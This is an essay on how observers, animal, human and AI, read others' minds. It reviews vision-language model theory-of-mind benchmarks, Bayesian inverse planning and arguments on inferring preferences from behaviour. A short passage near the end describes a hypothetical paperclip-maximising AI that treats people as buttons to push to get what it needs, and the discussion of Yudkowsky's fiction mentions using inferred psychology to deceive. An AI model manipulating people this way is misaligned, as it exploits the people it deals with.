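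Resemblance can also mislead people into expecting a dog to feel as they would. Holly Molinaro filmed her father's dog Oliver, a 14-year-old pointer-beagle mix (Science News, *You might be reading your dog's moods wrong*), in pleasant and unpleasant situations. She and Clive Wynne then edited some of the films so that Oliver seemed to be reacting to something else. Viewers judged his mood by the situation they thought he was in, even though his behaviour was the same. ASU News' *Think you understand your dog?* (2025) attributes such mistakes partly to people projecting human emotions onto their pets. Using the situation is reasonable when a dog's preferences are known, and people do the same with human faces. It goes wrong when the observer focuses so much on the situation that they largely ignore the dog's behaviour.

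Amici and colleagues report that dogs appear to recognise human emotions better than chimpanzees do, perhaps because people bred from the dogs that communicated with them best. If so, a species can become good at reading another without coming to resemble it very closely.

An observer can share much of the human body plan and still not see what people see. In one experiment, researchers tracked the eyes of six rhesus monkeys as they watched the clips from the animated triangles task. People's gaze rests longest at each point in clips of mental interactions and shortest in clips of random movement. The monkeys' gaze did not follow this pattern, and the differences between types of clip disappeared once the researchers accounted for the amount of movement. The monkeys looked at the clips only 30 per cent of the time. Macaques do keep track of some of what others know, since they prefer to steal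 food from people who are unaware of them. They may not care about triangles, or about interactions modelled on human social life, such as mocking, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well monkeys read one another.

### Where resemblance helps and where experience can replace it

Observers who differed from the people they watched were at the clearest disadvantage when cues were sparse. People born without arms had trouble reading movements shown as dots but not those in ordinary video, and people who cannot feel pain had trouble judging how painful an injury was when they couldn't see or hear the victim's reaction. We should expect this if resemblance supplies part of the observer's prior, since a prior matters most when evidence is thin. Tests that use clear videos or long conversations will therefore tend to understate how much resemblance helps with sparse cues.

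Even so, these observers could read a fair amount from sparse cues, so having a body or feelings like the other person's seems helpful but not strictly necessary. It is less clear how far experience could make up the remaining difference. People can learn to see fear in a dog, so they can acquire some of this knowledge even about a species unlike their own. But the people born without arms had never seen point-light films before, and nobody gave them practice to see whether they would catch up. The people who could not feel pain had spent decades among people who could, and still underestimated others' pain in some cases.

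Group comparisons are hard to interpret because people usually have the most experience with those who resemble them. If a German reads German faces best, either resemblance or experience could explain it. Studies that separate the two, such as those of minorities and majorities, tend to support experience, while the findings on ape gestures are some evidence for resemblance.

None of these studies tested an observer who lacked planning and reasoning, the most abstract layer of the shared architecture. If people understand actions by running their own planning in reverse, someone without arms can still do that for a person reaching for a cup. The studies therefore leave open whether an observer could understand actions without any human-like planning, and what kind of planning would be similar enough.

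Each of the unusual human observers also lacked only one part of the usual human makeup. A person with a paralysed face still feels fear, and a person who feels no pain can still wince. These observers had watched other people every day and had grown up with people who talked to them, corrected their mistakes and reacted to what they did. That experience may explain why they did so well, but it may have helped only because they shared so much else with the people they were learning about. To test these two explanations, researchers would need a non-human observer with a great deal of information about people but no human body, emotions or childhood.

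## What current AI systems can read from the same cues

Vision-language models come close to meeting that description. They take in pictures and text and answer in words, and companies train them on enormous amounts of writing, photographs and video made by people. Researchers have begun giving them the tests that psychologists give people, including the animated triangles.

### The triangles in sixteen stills

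Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, to describe the 12 clips of the animated triangles task (*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*). The instructions gave no hint that the clips were about minds.

On the mental-state clips, the models' descriptions averaged 2.31 for intentionality, compared with 4.3 for typical adults. A description in which the triangles merely act together scores 2. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, averaged 3.1 and the worst, Grok 4.3, averaged 1.0. The models' descriptions also fitted the designers' plots less well than adults' descriptions do (0.94 against 1.7, out of 3). The models came much closer to people on the random and goal-directed clips.

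The models' average was closer to that of a group of autistic adults, who scored 2.9 for intentionality and 0.5 for fit. The resemblance is loose because the autistic adults attributed more intention than the models did and matched the plots less well. Two observers can also get the same low score for different reasons.

One possible reason in the models' case is that they saw stills instead of video. Each clip lasts about 20 seconds, and the models got it as a single picture made of 16 numbered stills, one for every 1.25 seconds. A triangle can turn, pause and speed up again between two stills, and people rely on such changes to see a shape as alive. Zhang and colleagues chose this format after comparing it with video on one older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using three clips. The intentionality scores for the two formats differed by about 0.7 points on average. That is over a third of the gap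 between the models and adults, so the format could matter a good deal.

The scoring is another weakness, because human raters scored the adults' descriptions while three smaller AI models scored the nine models' descriptions. The AI judges came within half a point of the expected scores on 14 published examples, but nobody compared their scores for the nine models' descriptions with human ratings.

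Zhang and colleagues also gave four of the models the stills in reverse order, and then only one still from the middle of each clip. The table shows the average scores for the mental-state clips.

| What the four models saw | Intentionality (0–5) | Fit with the plot (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen stills in order | 2.65 | 1.08 |
| Sixteen stills reversed | 2.56 | 1.06 |
| One still | 1.96 | 0.73 |

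Nearly everyone who saw Heider and Simmel's film backwards still described human actions, so reversal need not lower the intentionality score. But those viewers told very different stories from the people who saw it forwards, whereas the models' descriptions fitted the original plots about as well in either direction. The models got about three-quarters of the intentionality score from a single still. They therefore seem to have based much of their answers on how the picture looked, such as a large and a small triangle beside an enclosure, and little on the order of events. Each model described each clip only once in these two checks, so the figures are rough.

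### How models handle movement

To tell whether a triangle is coaxing or retreating, a viewer must be able to see which way it is moving. In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this simpler ability with films of a single shape moving left, right, up or down. Most of the models did little better than guessing among the four directions. LLaVA-Video-7B, a small open model, was right 28 per cent of the time.

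The researchers then trained a simple classifier to recover the direction of movement from the output of that model's visual component, and it was right 99.8 per cent of the time. A classifier applied to the last stage before the answer was still right about 95 per cent of the time. So information about the direction was present in the model, but the model had not connected it to the right words. Hints in the instructions raised the model's accuracy only to 35 per cent, while training on 100,000 artificial films raised it to 99.7 per cent. After this training, the model was right only 61 per cent of the time on harder films, in which cut-out photographs of objects moved across real scenes.

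If the models that described the triangles have the same defect, their low scores may reflect trouble linking movement to language more than trouble understanding minds. This is a guess, because Lee and colleagues tested older and mostly smaller models. Some of the larger ones also did better. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, got 70 per cent on the simplest films.

*Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) found that AI models had trouble with bare visual cues. The test used point-light films of people dancing, sweeping a floor or shaking hands, and multiple-choice questions with three possible answers. For films of one person, six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 29 and 46 per cent, where guessing would give 33 per cent. Human accuracy was about 93 per cent, but only two people took the test.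 The models saw just eight consecutive small frames, about a third of a second at ordinary film speed. Viewers in Vannuscorps and Caramazza's experiment needed nearly a second to name a mimed action even in ordinary video, so if the two people saw the whole films, the comparison was unfair to the models.

The other test used photographs, so movement could not be the problem. Zhang, Feng and colleagues photographed a person at a table looking at one of two, three or four objects (*Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, 2025). People picked the right object 89 per cent of the time, but 94 of 111 models did not reliably do better than guessing. A later version of the paper added GPT-5.2, which was right 31 per cent of the time with four objects, compared with 76 per cent for people and 25 per cent for guessing.

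The models mostly followed the direction of the head and made little or no use of the eyes. The researchers think the main cause is that the training pictures contain few clear views of eyes, and fewer still in which the eyes and head point different ways. To check this, they further trained a program built for judging gaze on about 1,600 of their own photographs. The program has no eyes of its own, but its accuracy on new photographs where the eyes and head pointed different ways rose from 16 to 34 per cent. The same three people appeared in both the training and test photographs, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with their faces.

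### Newer models and real video

The tests of dots and gaze are old for this field, and even the nine models that described the triangles in August now have newer versions. *PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), published in October, tested 17 models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Models that could take video and sound directly did so, and the others got up to 64 stills and a transcript. The 1,000 questions about everyday scenes ask what people are doing, how they feel, what they need and how someone should respond.

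Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 86 per cent, Claude Opus 5 scored 82 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 81 per cent. The correct answers are those that five researchers trained in psychology all accepted, so the scores measure agreement with informed observers more than accuracy about the people on film.

Much of the score may also have little to do with the film. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 64 per cent when given the questions without any video or sound, and 77 per cent with the full material. The wording of the wrong options may have revealed some answers. The model may also have learned what people in such situations usually feel and need, which would give it a strong prior.

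The models did worst at judging whether and when to step into a situation. The best model was right 67 per cent of the time. About half of all the models' correct answers came with reasons that the scene contradicted or only weakly supported.

*AffToM* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test in November. Its most difficult questions ask what one person in a video thinks another person feels. In one scene, a wife reads a forged medical report saying her husband is infertile, and he concludes that she feels wronged. He later sees her find the real report and has to revise what he thinks she believes, and therefore what he thinks she feels. No model reached 60 per cent on questions of this kind. The scores probably differ from October's partly because the researchers favoured questions whose answers a language model could not guess from the text alone, which removes much of the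 help that a good prior gives.

Models' accuracy also depends on the type of mental state. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) compares people and models on video filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. Both have to infer what the wearer wants, believes and will do next. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86 per cent on goals, almost the same as people (88). It scored 47 per cent on beliefs, compared with 72 for people, and 40 per cent on next actions, compared with 78. A pan and an onion on the counter reveal a cook's goal fairly well, but what the cook believes is in the fridge depends on what happened earlier.

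The newest models are therefore good at reading ordinary scenes full of faces, speech and familiar objects, and much weaker when one person's feelings depend on another's beliefs. The finding about the triangles still stands, since they have no faces, speech or objects, but these results make the August scores an unreliable measure of how well AI systems understand people in general.

### Using what another person can see

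Zhang and colleagues also gave their nine models a version of the director task, with coloured blocks on a table and a partition that hides one block from the director. In one scene, the partition hides the large block, so when the director asks for the largest block, the right answer is the medium one.

The models correctly reported which blocks the director could see 71 per cent of the time, but chose the right block to move only 12 per cent of the time. On 78 per cent of trials they chose the block that the director could not see. Seven of the nine models never chose correctly in the 12 scenes, Claude Opus 4.7 did so once, and Gemini 3.0 Pro did so every time. Adults are also better at reporting what the director sees than at following the director's instructions, but in comparable studies their gap was about 44 percentage points, compared with 59 for the models.

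When nothing was hidden from the director, the seven models that took this check each chose correctly in at least 11 of the 12 scenes, so the failures were not due to trouble perceiving the scenes or understanding the word "largest". On the original task, making the models first list what the director could see and then choose a block raised average accuracy to 59 per cent. GPT-5.5 went from none right to 10 out of 12, though GPT-5.4 stayed at none.

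The models may have made these errors because the hidden block best matched the words, as the hidden candle does in the human version. The errors don't necessarily mean that the models were simulating the director badly.

### Stories and games in writing

Models match human social judgments more closely when someone has already described the behaviour in words. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) tested how well models matched people's judgments of which social videos were alike. A language model given captions did better than every video model that had not been trained on such judgments. After this training, the video models accounted for part of people's judgments that the captions did not, so people also rely on things they see but do not put into words.

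*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that language models often do as well as people or better on written stories about what a character believes. Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to understanding, because models have also failed after simple changes to the stories. For example, if Anne's box in the Sally story were made of glass, Sally would see the ball in it, but a system that had only learned the familiar plot would still answer that she would look in the basket.

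Tomer Ullman demonstrated this weakness in 2023, but models have changed too much since then for his result to establish what current ones do. The director task is better evidence. Several models from 2026 went from almost no correct answers to nearly all correct when the researchers changed only how they asked the question. That is a real weakness in a system meant to act on what others know, but it also means the models could work out the answer. Their trouble with gaze was different, because telling them how to solve the task made almost no difference.

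Games avoid the problem of familiar plots, because the player has to keep responding to an opponent. Sohail and colleagues tested various models on two text-based games, over 2,099 runs, and compared the results with those of 251 people. In one, the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The models and the people played the employee against a program that adapted to the player's choices and allowed for the player adapting in turn. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, while DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much less under ordinary instructions.

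The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with the moves renamed as letters so that a model could not rely on what people usually write about the game. Players met three opponents, ranging from one that took no account of the player to one that reasoned about what the player expected. GPT-5 adjusted its play to each opponent and did better than people. This is good evidence that a language model can anticipate a reasoning opponent from a short record of moves. It is weaker evidence that a model can read people, because the opponents in both games were programs, although the human players believed they were facing a person.

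### Combining a language model with Bayes' rule

The inverse planning models in the maze and food-truck experiments could weigh explanations properly, but only those that a researcher had listed. A language model has the opposite strengths: it can suggest explanations for almost any situation but may weigh them badly. Several groups have therefore combined the two. In outline, such a hybrid works like this:

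1. The language model turns the scene into a description, such as "a man opens the fridge, closes it and opens a cupboard".
2. It proposes goals and beliefs that could lie behind the behaviour.
3. For each proposal, it estimates how likely a person with that goal and those beliefs would be to act this way.
4. A separate program combines these estimates with the prior by Bayes' rule, and repeats the calculation as the person does more.

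Suppose the language model generates two possible goals for the man, milk and a snack, with prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The model estimates that someone who wants milk would go on to the cupboard with probability 0.1, and someone who wants a snack with probability 0.5. Multiplying each prior by its estimate gives 0.06 for milk and 0.20 for a snack, so the probability that he wants a snack is 0.20 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.77. If the answer is wrong, a researcher can see which estimate caused the error. Chen and colleagues' model of the shared burrito used part of this method, with a language model generating other things the pair could have done.

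*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes such hybrids as efficient and robust on complex real-life scenes. But they depend on the first step, writing down what happens. This is harder for the way one triangle edges towards another than for an action like "opens a cupboard", and it remains unclear whether hybrids can handle continuous movement.

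Sohail and colleagues tested a simpler method without the Bayesian step. The language model only predicted the opponent's next move in the inspection game, and a fixed rule then chose the best reply. The average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8 for GPT-4.1, from 18.0 to 25.1 for DeepSeek and from 14.2 to 22.4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With this method, GPT-4.1 did about as well as people.

These gains are large, but better mindreading can explain only GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1 predicted the opponent's moves better than chance, while DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse. DeepSeek and Gemini may have earned more because they became harder to exploit. Players who switched more often between working and shirking generally earned more, and the opponent profited from players whose moves it could anticipate. A hybrid's higher score is therefore convincing evidence of better inference only if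 its predictions also improve.

### What training on human records can show

Qwen3.5-9B's score of 64 per cent without any video suggests that a system can learn what to expect of people's feelings and needs without a human body or upbringing. GPT-5's results in the games suggest the same about strategic reasoning. If so, an observer can have the prior without being built like a person. But the models learned these expectations from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so their success does not show that an observer built differently from people could learn them from little data. That training may be the only reason the models need few cues about a particular person.

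A defender of the resemblance view can also question how unlike people these models are. A system that learns to continue human writing gets better at it by predicting how a person would reason from one sentence to the next, so it might pick up some human ways of reasoning along with the facts. A language model would then share part of the third layer of human architecture, planning and reasoning, despite having none of the first two.

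The evidence is mixed. Sohail and colleagues fitted the same mathematical models of strategic thinking to people and to language models, and found signs that both reason about an opponent's beliefs, but they warn that different processes can produce identical choices. On visual tasks, the AI models make mistakes that people don't. They follow the direction of the head when the eyes point elsewhere, and their accounts of the triangles fit the plot equally well when the order of events is reversed. Plausibly, the models are most like people in thinking that people have written down, and least like them in what people perceive without describing.

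Even if models reason partly as people do, they learned to reason that way, which would count against the claim that only beings built alike can have the necessary prior. An observer might still need to think somewhat like a person, however it comes to do so. Models trained on human records cannot be used to test this weaker claim, because any success could come from the human thinking in those records.

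Systems without such records provide a cleaner test, and Ying and colleagues built one. They made 100 short test films in the style of Heider and Simmel, in which two shapes push objects around, help each other or get in each other's way. A simulation assigns the shapes goals and moves them towards those goals, so each film has a correct answer. People picked the right goal from 36 possibilities 78 per cent of the time, and correctly judged whether the shapes were friendly, neutral or hostile to each other 89 per cent of the time.

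Their program, called SIMPLE, is an inverse planner with a physics engine. It guesses each shape's goal, its strength and its attitude to the other, simulates what would follow, and compares the result with the film. The probability it gives to the observed movement under a set of guesses is proportional to

exp(−β × total distance between simulated and observed positions)

where β is a fixed number. It then looks at a stretch of film where the simulation went wrong, revises its guesses, and tries again.

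SIMPLE did not learn from human films, writing or judgments, yet its answers correlated with people's at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships. Both correlations were below 0.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was trained on human records. SIMPLE was about as accurate as people on three of the four kinds of film. It did worse when the shapes competed for one object, getting 59 per cent of the goals right, compared with 76 per cent for people.

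The comparison favored SIMPLE. It received the exact positions of the shapes, so it did not have to detect them, and it explained the films with much the same kind of simulation that had produced them. It also had a built-in assumption that agents pursue goals efficiently and may care about helping or hindering each other.

A third program in the comparison, SocialGNN, had no such assumptions and learned only from a few hundred labeled simulated films. When two shapes pulled the same object in opposite directions, it tended to classify them as partners because they moved together, and it never correctly classified the relationship in films where the shapes competed. Of the two programs that worked without human records, only the one with knowledge of agents written in by people came close to human viewers.

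## How a nonhuman reasoner could make up for the missing resemblance

SIMPLE's makers gave it a prior by building in assumptions about how agents behave. A nonhuman reasoner without a built-in prior would need another source. It might come to assume on its own that agents plan efficiently, learn from the records people have left, infer people's likely drives from biology, or build a model of a human brain.

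### The assumption that people plan efficiently

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, gives a reason to think that any intelligent being would arrive at this assumption. He argues that every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, and needs some way to represent objects, causes and goals in order to manage them. It also has to break hard problems into easier ones, remember what worked before, and make a rough plan before filling in the details. Minsky expected aliens to do all this because these methods are easy to evolve and seem to have no easy alternatives.

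Minsky's evidence comes from an experiment with very simple computer programs. He and his student Daniel Bobrow went through the first few thousand possible programs of a certain kind. Most stopped, erased their input or repeated the same steps for ever. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by making a string of symbols one longer each time. Minsky drew from this a general principle he called sparseness: when simple processes produce similar things, those things are usually identical. On this principle, any mind that tries simple ideas before complicated ones will find the same arithmetic. He suspected that the same is true of ideas about objects, causes and goals, but he did not test that, and he called his own arguments very weak.

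If he is right, a nonhuman observer that isn't built like a person would still share the third layer of architecture, planning and reasoning, because it had faced the same constraints as people. With almost no data about human beings, it could expect that a woman who turns and runs wants something and is taking a quick way to get it. It would still have to find out how hard running is for her, and it would have little idea what she wants.

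A nonhuman reasoner is unlikely to learn about human humour or emotions from Minsky's sparseness argument, which holds that different intelligences will arrive at the same simple ideas because there are few of them. *Humans in Funny Suits*, the essay in which Yudkowsky introduced empathic inference, does not mention Minsky but amounts to a reply. Yudkowsky imagines readers insisting that evolution must give every intelligent species a sense of humour, and compares them to people who speak English very loudly and slowly in a foreign country. Aliens may also have emotions that no human has felt, and building complicated things does not require emotions, since natural selection does it without any. The two views are compatible, because Minsky expected sparseness to fail for complicated things, which can take many forms, and humour is probably one of these.

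The planning assumption also misleads observers when people make systematic mistakes. In work by Banerjee and colleagues, an observer wrongly assumes that drivers notice everything, and can explain their routes by supposing that they get a bonus for crossing ice. This observer could conclude that a driver who had failed to think about the ice likes crossing it.

An observer can know exactly how a person plans and still not fully recover what the person wants. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour determines a planner's rewards only up to a "potential", a number attached to each situation. Suppose a man feels some pleasure on entering any room and an equal displeasure on leaving it. Over time the two cancel, so he takes the same routes as a man who feels neither. An observer can still predict his routes through the same house without knowing whether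 he has these feelings.

Predictions about new circumstances are less reliable. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an agent that plans perfectly and an observer who knows what it is trying to maximise and has seen the results of every choice. In their example, a medical AI has learned exactly how well each of two treatments works, and the observer wants to predict which it would choose for patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed level. The AI might believe a causal model in which the first treatment would succeed in 20 per cent of these patients and the second in 80 per cent, or one in which the rates would be 80 and 40 per cent. Both models fit everything the AI has seen and done, so the observer cannot tell which treatment it would choose. Observers can sometimes rule choices out, mainly when the new circumstances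 were already common in what they saw. The result should apply to people to the extent that they also act on a model of how the world works.

### The records people have left

Books, letters, films and conversations contain much of what the planning assumption leaves out. A system that has never laughed can learn from them that people enjoy Marx Brothers films, which scenes they laugh at, and who tends not to find the films funny. They also show how people differ, which an observer can't learn by consulting a single mind, even a human one. But language models needed an enormous amount of text to learn such things, and it is unclear how well a reasoner would do with a single shelf of books.

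*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes another limit, using the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make up something plausible. A diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it, so the rest of what is in that brain can't be inferred from it. This limit matters less for reading strangers. An observer watching a woman in the street doesn't know her memories either, and mostly needs to know what people in her position usually want, which a model could learn better from a million people's diaries than from hers alone.

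Gaps that all the diaries share are more serious, because more diaries would not fill them. Few people write down what everyone around them can see or feel, which is also why people born blind cannot learn the colours of animals very well from sighted people's talk. Video might fill some of these gaps.

### Likely drives, from biology and evolution

A reasoner without human records could start from what kind of animal people are. They starve without food, freeze without warmth, have helpless young and live in groups, so they probably want food, warmth, the survival of their children and the goodwill of their neighbours. In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky reasons this way about sympathy, suggesting that it began between parents and children or between siblings, because helping a relative usually helped pass on shared genes, and later spread to allies who could return a favour. Someone who smiles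 when friends smile and winces when they wince will help them in many situations without a separate urge for each.

A nonhuman reasoner can also use biology to judge how far to generalise from one person to another. Yudkowsky argues in *Humans in Funny Suits* that members of a sexually reproducing species have to be much alike, because each child combines genes from two parents and the complicated parts must fit together. A reasoner who accepted this could study a few people closely and expect the rest to have the same basic emotions.

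To go beyond such basics, the reasoner would need to know a great deal about the human body and about how people's ancestors lived, much of which has left no trace. It could predict hunger much more easily than embarrassment. Even with that knowledge, it would face several possibilities, because selection can meet the same need in different ways. Vampire bats exchange favours too, but Yudkowsky contrasts their specific urge to feed allies with people's more general tendency to share feelings. He also knew that people feel sympathy before he looked for an explanation, so his account is poor evidence that a reasoner could have predicted it.

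### How much a far stronger reasoner could infer

Yudkowsky nevertheless expects a powerful enough reasoner to infer a great deal from very little data. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he imagines a human race much cleverer than the real one. Stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern that carries about four million bits before it stops. Another batch arrives ten years later. The batches are frames of a film from another universe, and after a few frames scientists have worked out a good deal of that universe's physics. Millennia later, people see tentacled creatures trying to teach them the word "rock". Evolutionary psychologists work out how the creatures could have evolved and guess at their psychology, and people use those guesses to deceive the creatures.

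This is consistent with his claim that people can predict each other only by making their own brains imitate other people's, because that claim is about how much a human investigator can work out in a lifetime, while the story is about how much the evidence contains. To the aliens, the people in the story seem to learn alien psychology and win the aliens' trust in about half an hour, which is apparently millions of years for the people. A machine that thought faster than real people by the same factor could test hypotheses about their minds that no human scientist would live long enough to reach.

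Yudkowsky accepts that evidence sets a limit, since one bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. That limit is generous, because twenty useful bits could pick out one explanation from a million equally likely ones, and a few seconds of video contain millions of bits. But most of those bits may be useless. A computational physicist who writes as titotal raised this objection to Yudkowsky's remark, in the same essay, that a superintelligence would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. The attraction between two apples half a metre apart is billions of times weaker than the force of a gentle breeze, so a webcam cannot detect it. Later frames also add less and less, because they mostly repeat earlier ones. As a final argument, titotal revealed that the post's own pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made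 with software that included no theory of gravity.

The same is true of minds. If a passing thought moves no muscle, even a superintelligence could not detect it in a silent film of the thinker. *That Alien Message* is also fiction, so it can show that Yudkowsky's two positions are consistent but not that a real reasoner would succeed. Extra thinking can replace resemblance only if what the reasoner sees, together with what it already knows, bears on the question.

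### A working model of a human brain

A nonhuman reasoner could also use an emulation of a human brain as a tool. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which gives the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, down to some chosen level of detail. Even a reasoner that did not think or feel like a person could put an emulation in someone's situation and see what it did, much as Dana used her own mind to predict whether Tom would leave the pub.

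According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, simulating a human brain would require recording its activity, mapping its wiring, and turning both into a working model. Researchers have already mapped the complete wiring of adult fruit fly brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping cost $16,500 per neuron for the first worm and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost over $8 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) extrapolates the trend to about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the total below $100 billion.

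A wiring map alone would not be enough, because it leaves out much of what determines how strongly neurons affect one another. By late 2025, nobody had recorded every impulse from more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. Several versions of a model often fit even good recordings equally well, so researchers also need to stimulate neurons and see what changes.

*Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. A cruder model might be enough for mindreading. Neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain responses help to explain how brains work (*Future of AI brain models sparks debate*, The Transmitter, 2026), but a mindreader could use good predictions without an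 explanation.

Even a perfect emulation of one person would have the usual weaknesses of simulation. It would be a sample of one, so an emulated sceptic would not think of ghosts when a dark room turned cold, though other people might. The reasoner would also have to give it the right inputs, which people often fail to do when they imagine someone else's situation. The emulation would produce only what the person would do or say.

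### Predicting people and knowing what they want

Even a reasoner that used these sources to predict what a person would do in every possible situation could not deduce what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. If the observer is free to choose the planner, any reward can fit the behaviour. For example, the same behaviour could come from a rational person with reward R, an anti-rational person with reward −R who always does what is worst by their own standards, or a person whose planner ignores rewards and produces that behaviour whatever they want.

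The agent on a line between goals A and B is a small example. Its chance of taking a step is proportional to exp(β × value), so making β negative means that it favours the worse step. If the values change sign as well, the two minus signs cancel:

exp((−β) × (−value)) = exp(β × value)

On this line, wanting B instead of A reverses which step is better, so three very different agents behave in the same way:

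| What the agent wants | How it chooses | Chance of a step towards A |
|---|---|---|
| A | Usually takes the better step (β = 1) | 88% |
| B | Usually takes the worse step (β = −1) | 88% |
| A or B | Out of habit, whatever it wants | 88% |

After two steps towards A, an observer who assumes that β is 1 will be 98 per cent sure that the agent wants A, while one who assumes that β is −1 will be 98 per cent sure that it wants B. Further steps cannot show which observer is right, because both expect the same steps.

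Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation, does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Reversing the sensible reading takes only two minus signs, so the two programs are about equally long. Other absurd readings are among the simplest of all, such as one in which a person is perfectly rational and wants, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing. Every reading has to contain a description of the person's behaviour, and this one adds almost nothing to it. The sensible reading has to add much more, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay, and why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

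The comparison depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible reading is more complex. But the reversed reading is a problem even without that conjecture. Minsky hoped that if two people unknowingly meant different things by "green", one meaning would probably be vastly more complicated, so both people would have settled on the simpler one. That hope is harder to sustain for wants, because the two readings are about equally simple.

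Evolution doesn't break the tie either, because an animal with both signs reversed would eat, flee and mate exactly like a normal one. Armstrong and Mindermann also discuss treating human biases as sensible in the environment where people evolved, but object that this wrongly assumes people want roughly what natural selection favoured.

Looking inside someone's head helps only if the observer can interpret what is there. In another of their examples, Alice calls Bob's bet in a game of poker. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that her hand is better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that his hand is better. An observer could tell which from her decision procedure, but only by already knowing which parts of it stood for the cards and which for Bob's behaviour, and an emulated brain would not come with those parts labelled.

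Prediction doesn't require choosing between these readings, since they all forecast the same behaviour. In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky describes an AI that cares only about making paperclips and treats people as machines with buttons. It could get people to do what it needs without taking any view of what they want. But mindreading means attributing mental states, and a helper who relied on the wrong reading would take the agent to B when it wanted to go to A. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that telling an informative advertisement from a manipulative one also requires knowing what people want.

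### Armstrong's explanation and his alien observer

People do judge what others want, and they often agree. Since the proof applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* (2020), Stuart Armstrong attributes these assumptions to an "empathy module" that works in much the same way in everyone, including when people apply it to themselves. The module also makes people see motives in the wind, the weather and the stock market. If it were weaker, they would make fewer of these mistakes but misjudge one another more often. Armstrong infers that the module comes from human evolution rather than pure logic, so people and aliens would probably misread each other's motives however much information they had.

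Elsewhere, he imagines an alien who studies people and concludes that they, like members of its own species, are sincere when they speak publicly and with strong emotion. The alien finds plenty of evidence for this. People praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, and because people also obey them, the alien takes the praise as sincere and the mockery as a social ritual. When someone calmly explains the mistake in private, the alien dismisses the explanation as insincere. If people then stage an emotional public announcement, they sound unnatural, and the alien adds an exception to its theory. It may still predict people's behavior extremely well.

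The story illustrates how a wrong assumption can survive a lot of evidence, but the alien could test part of its theory. It could check which kind of statement matches the facts when people have reason to lie, such as about who broke a vase. It has no independent check on what people really want. Armstrong is unsure whether the problem is unsolvable, and says a few key assumptions might be enough.

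He also infers an evolved module too quickly from people's agreement. Adults constantly tell children what other people want, so some of the shared assumptions may come from teaching. People also agree less than he suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

### Whether labelled examples would be enough

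In the comments on *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed that people simulate one another but denied that they need a special module to understand motivation. People learn what a doorknob is by hearing the word in several situations and noticing what the situations have in common. Byrnes thought an alien could learn what motivation is in the same way, from ten clear examples and a lot of unlabelled information and video about people. One example might be that someone in a normal state of mind who says "I want to do X" is probably motivated to do X. The alien would have to make sense of the world roughly as people do, but its drives could be quite different. Its concept of motivation would match the human one in clear cases and might differ in odd ones, where people are often unsure too.

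Armstrong answered that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas goals are interpretations that people put on agents. Two very different interpretations can be equally valid, even for someone who knows every physical fact. Byrnes replied with the example of a new factory worker who hears a colleague say that a machine is "flooping". The worker eventually connects the word with a certain noise, a loose belt and a gear out of place, without needing a theory of flooping. Byrnes saw no conflict with the proof, which he took to be about fitting people to a model of an agent with a reward, while the alien would only be learning which cases people call wanting.

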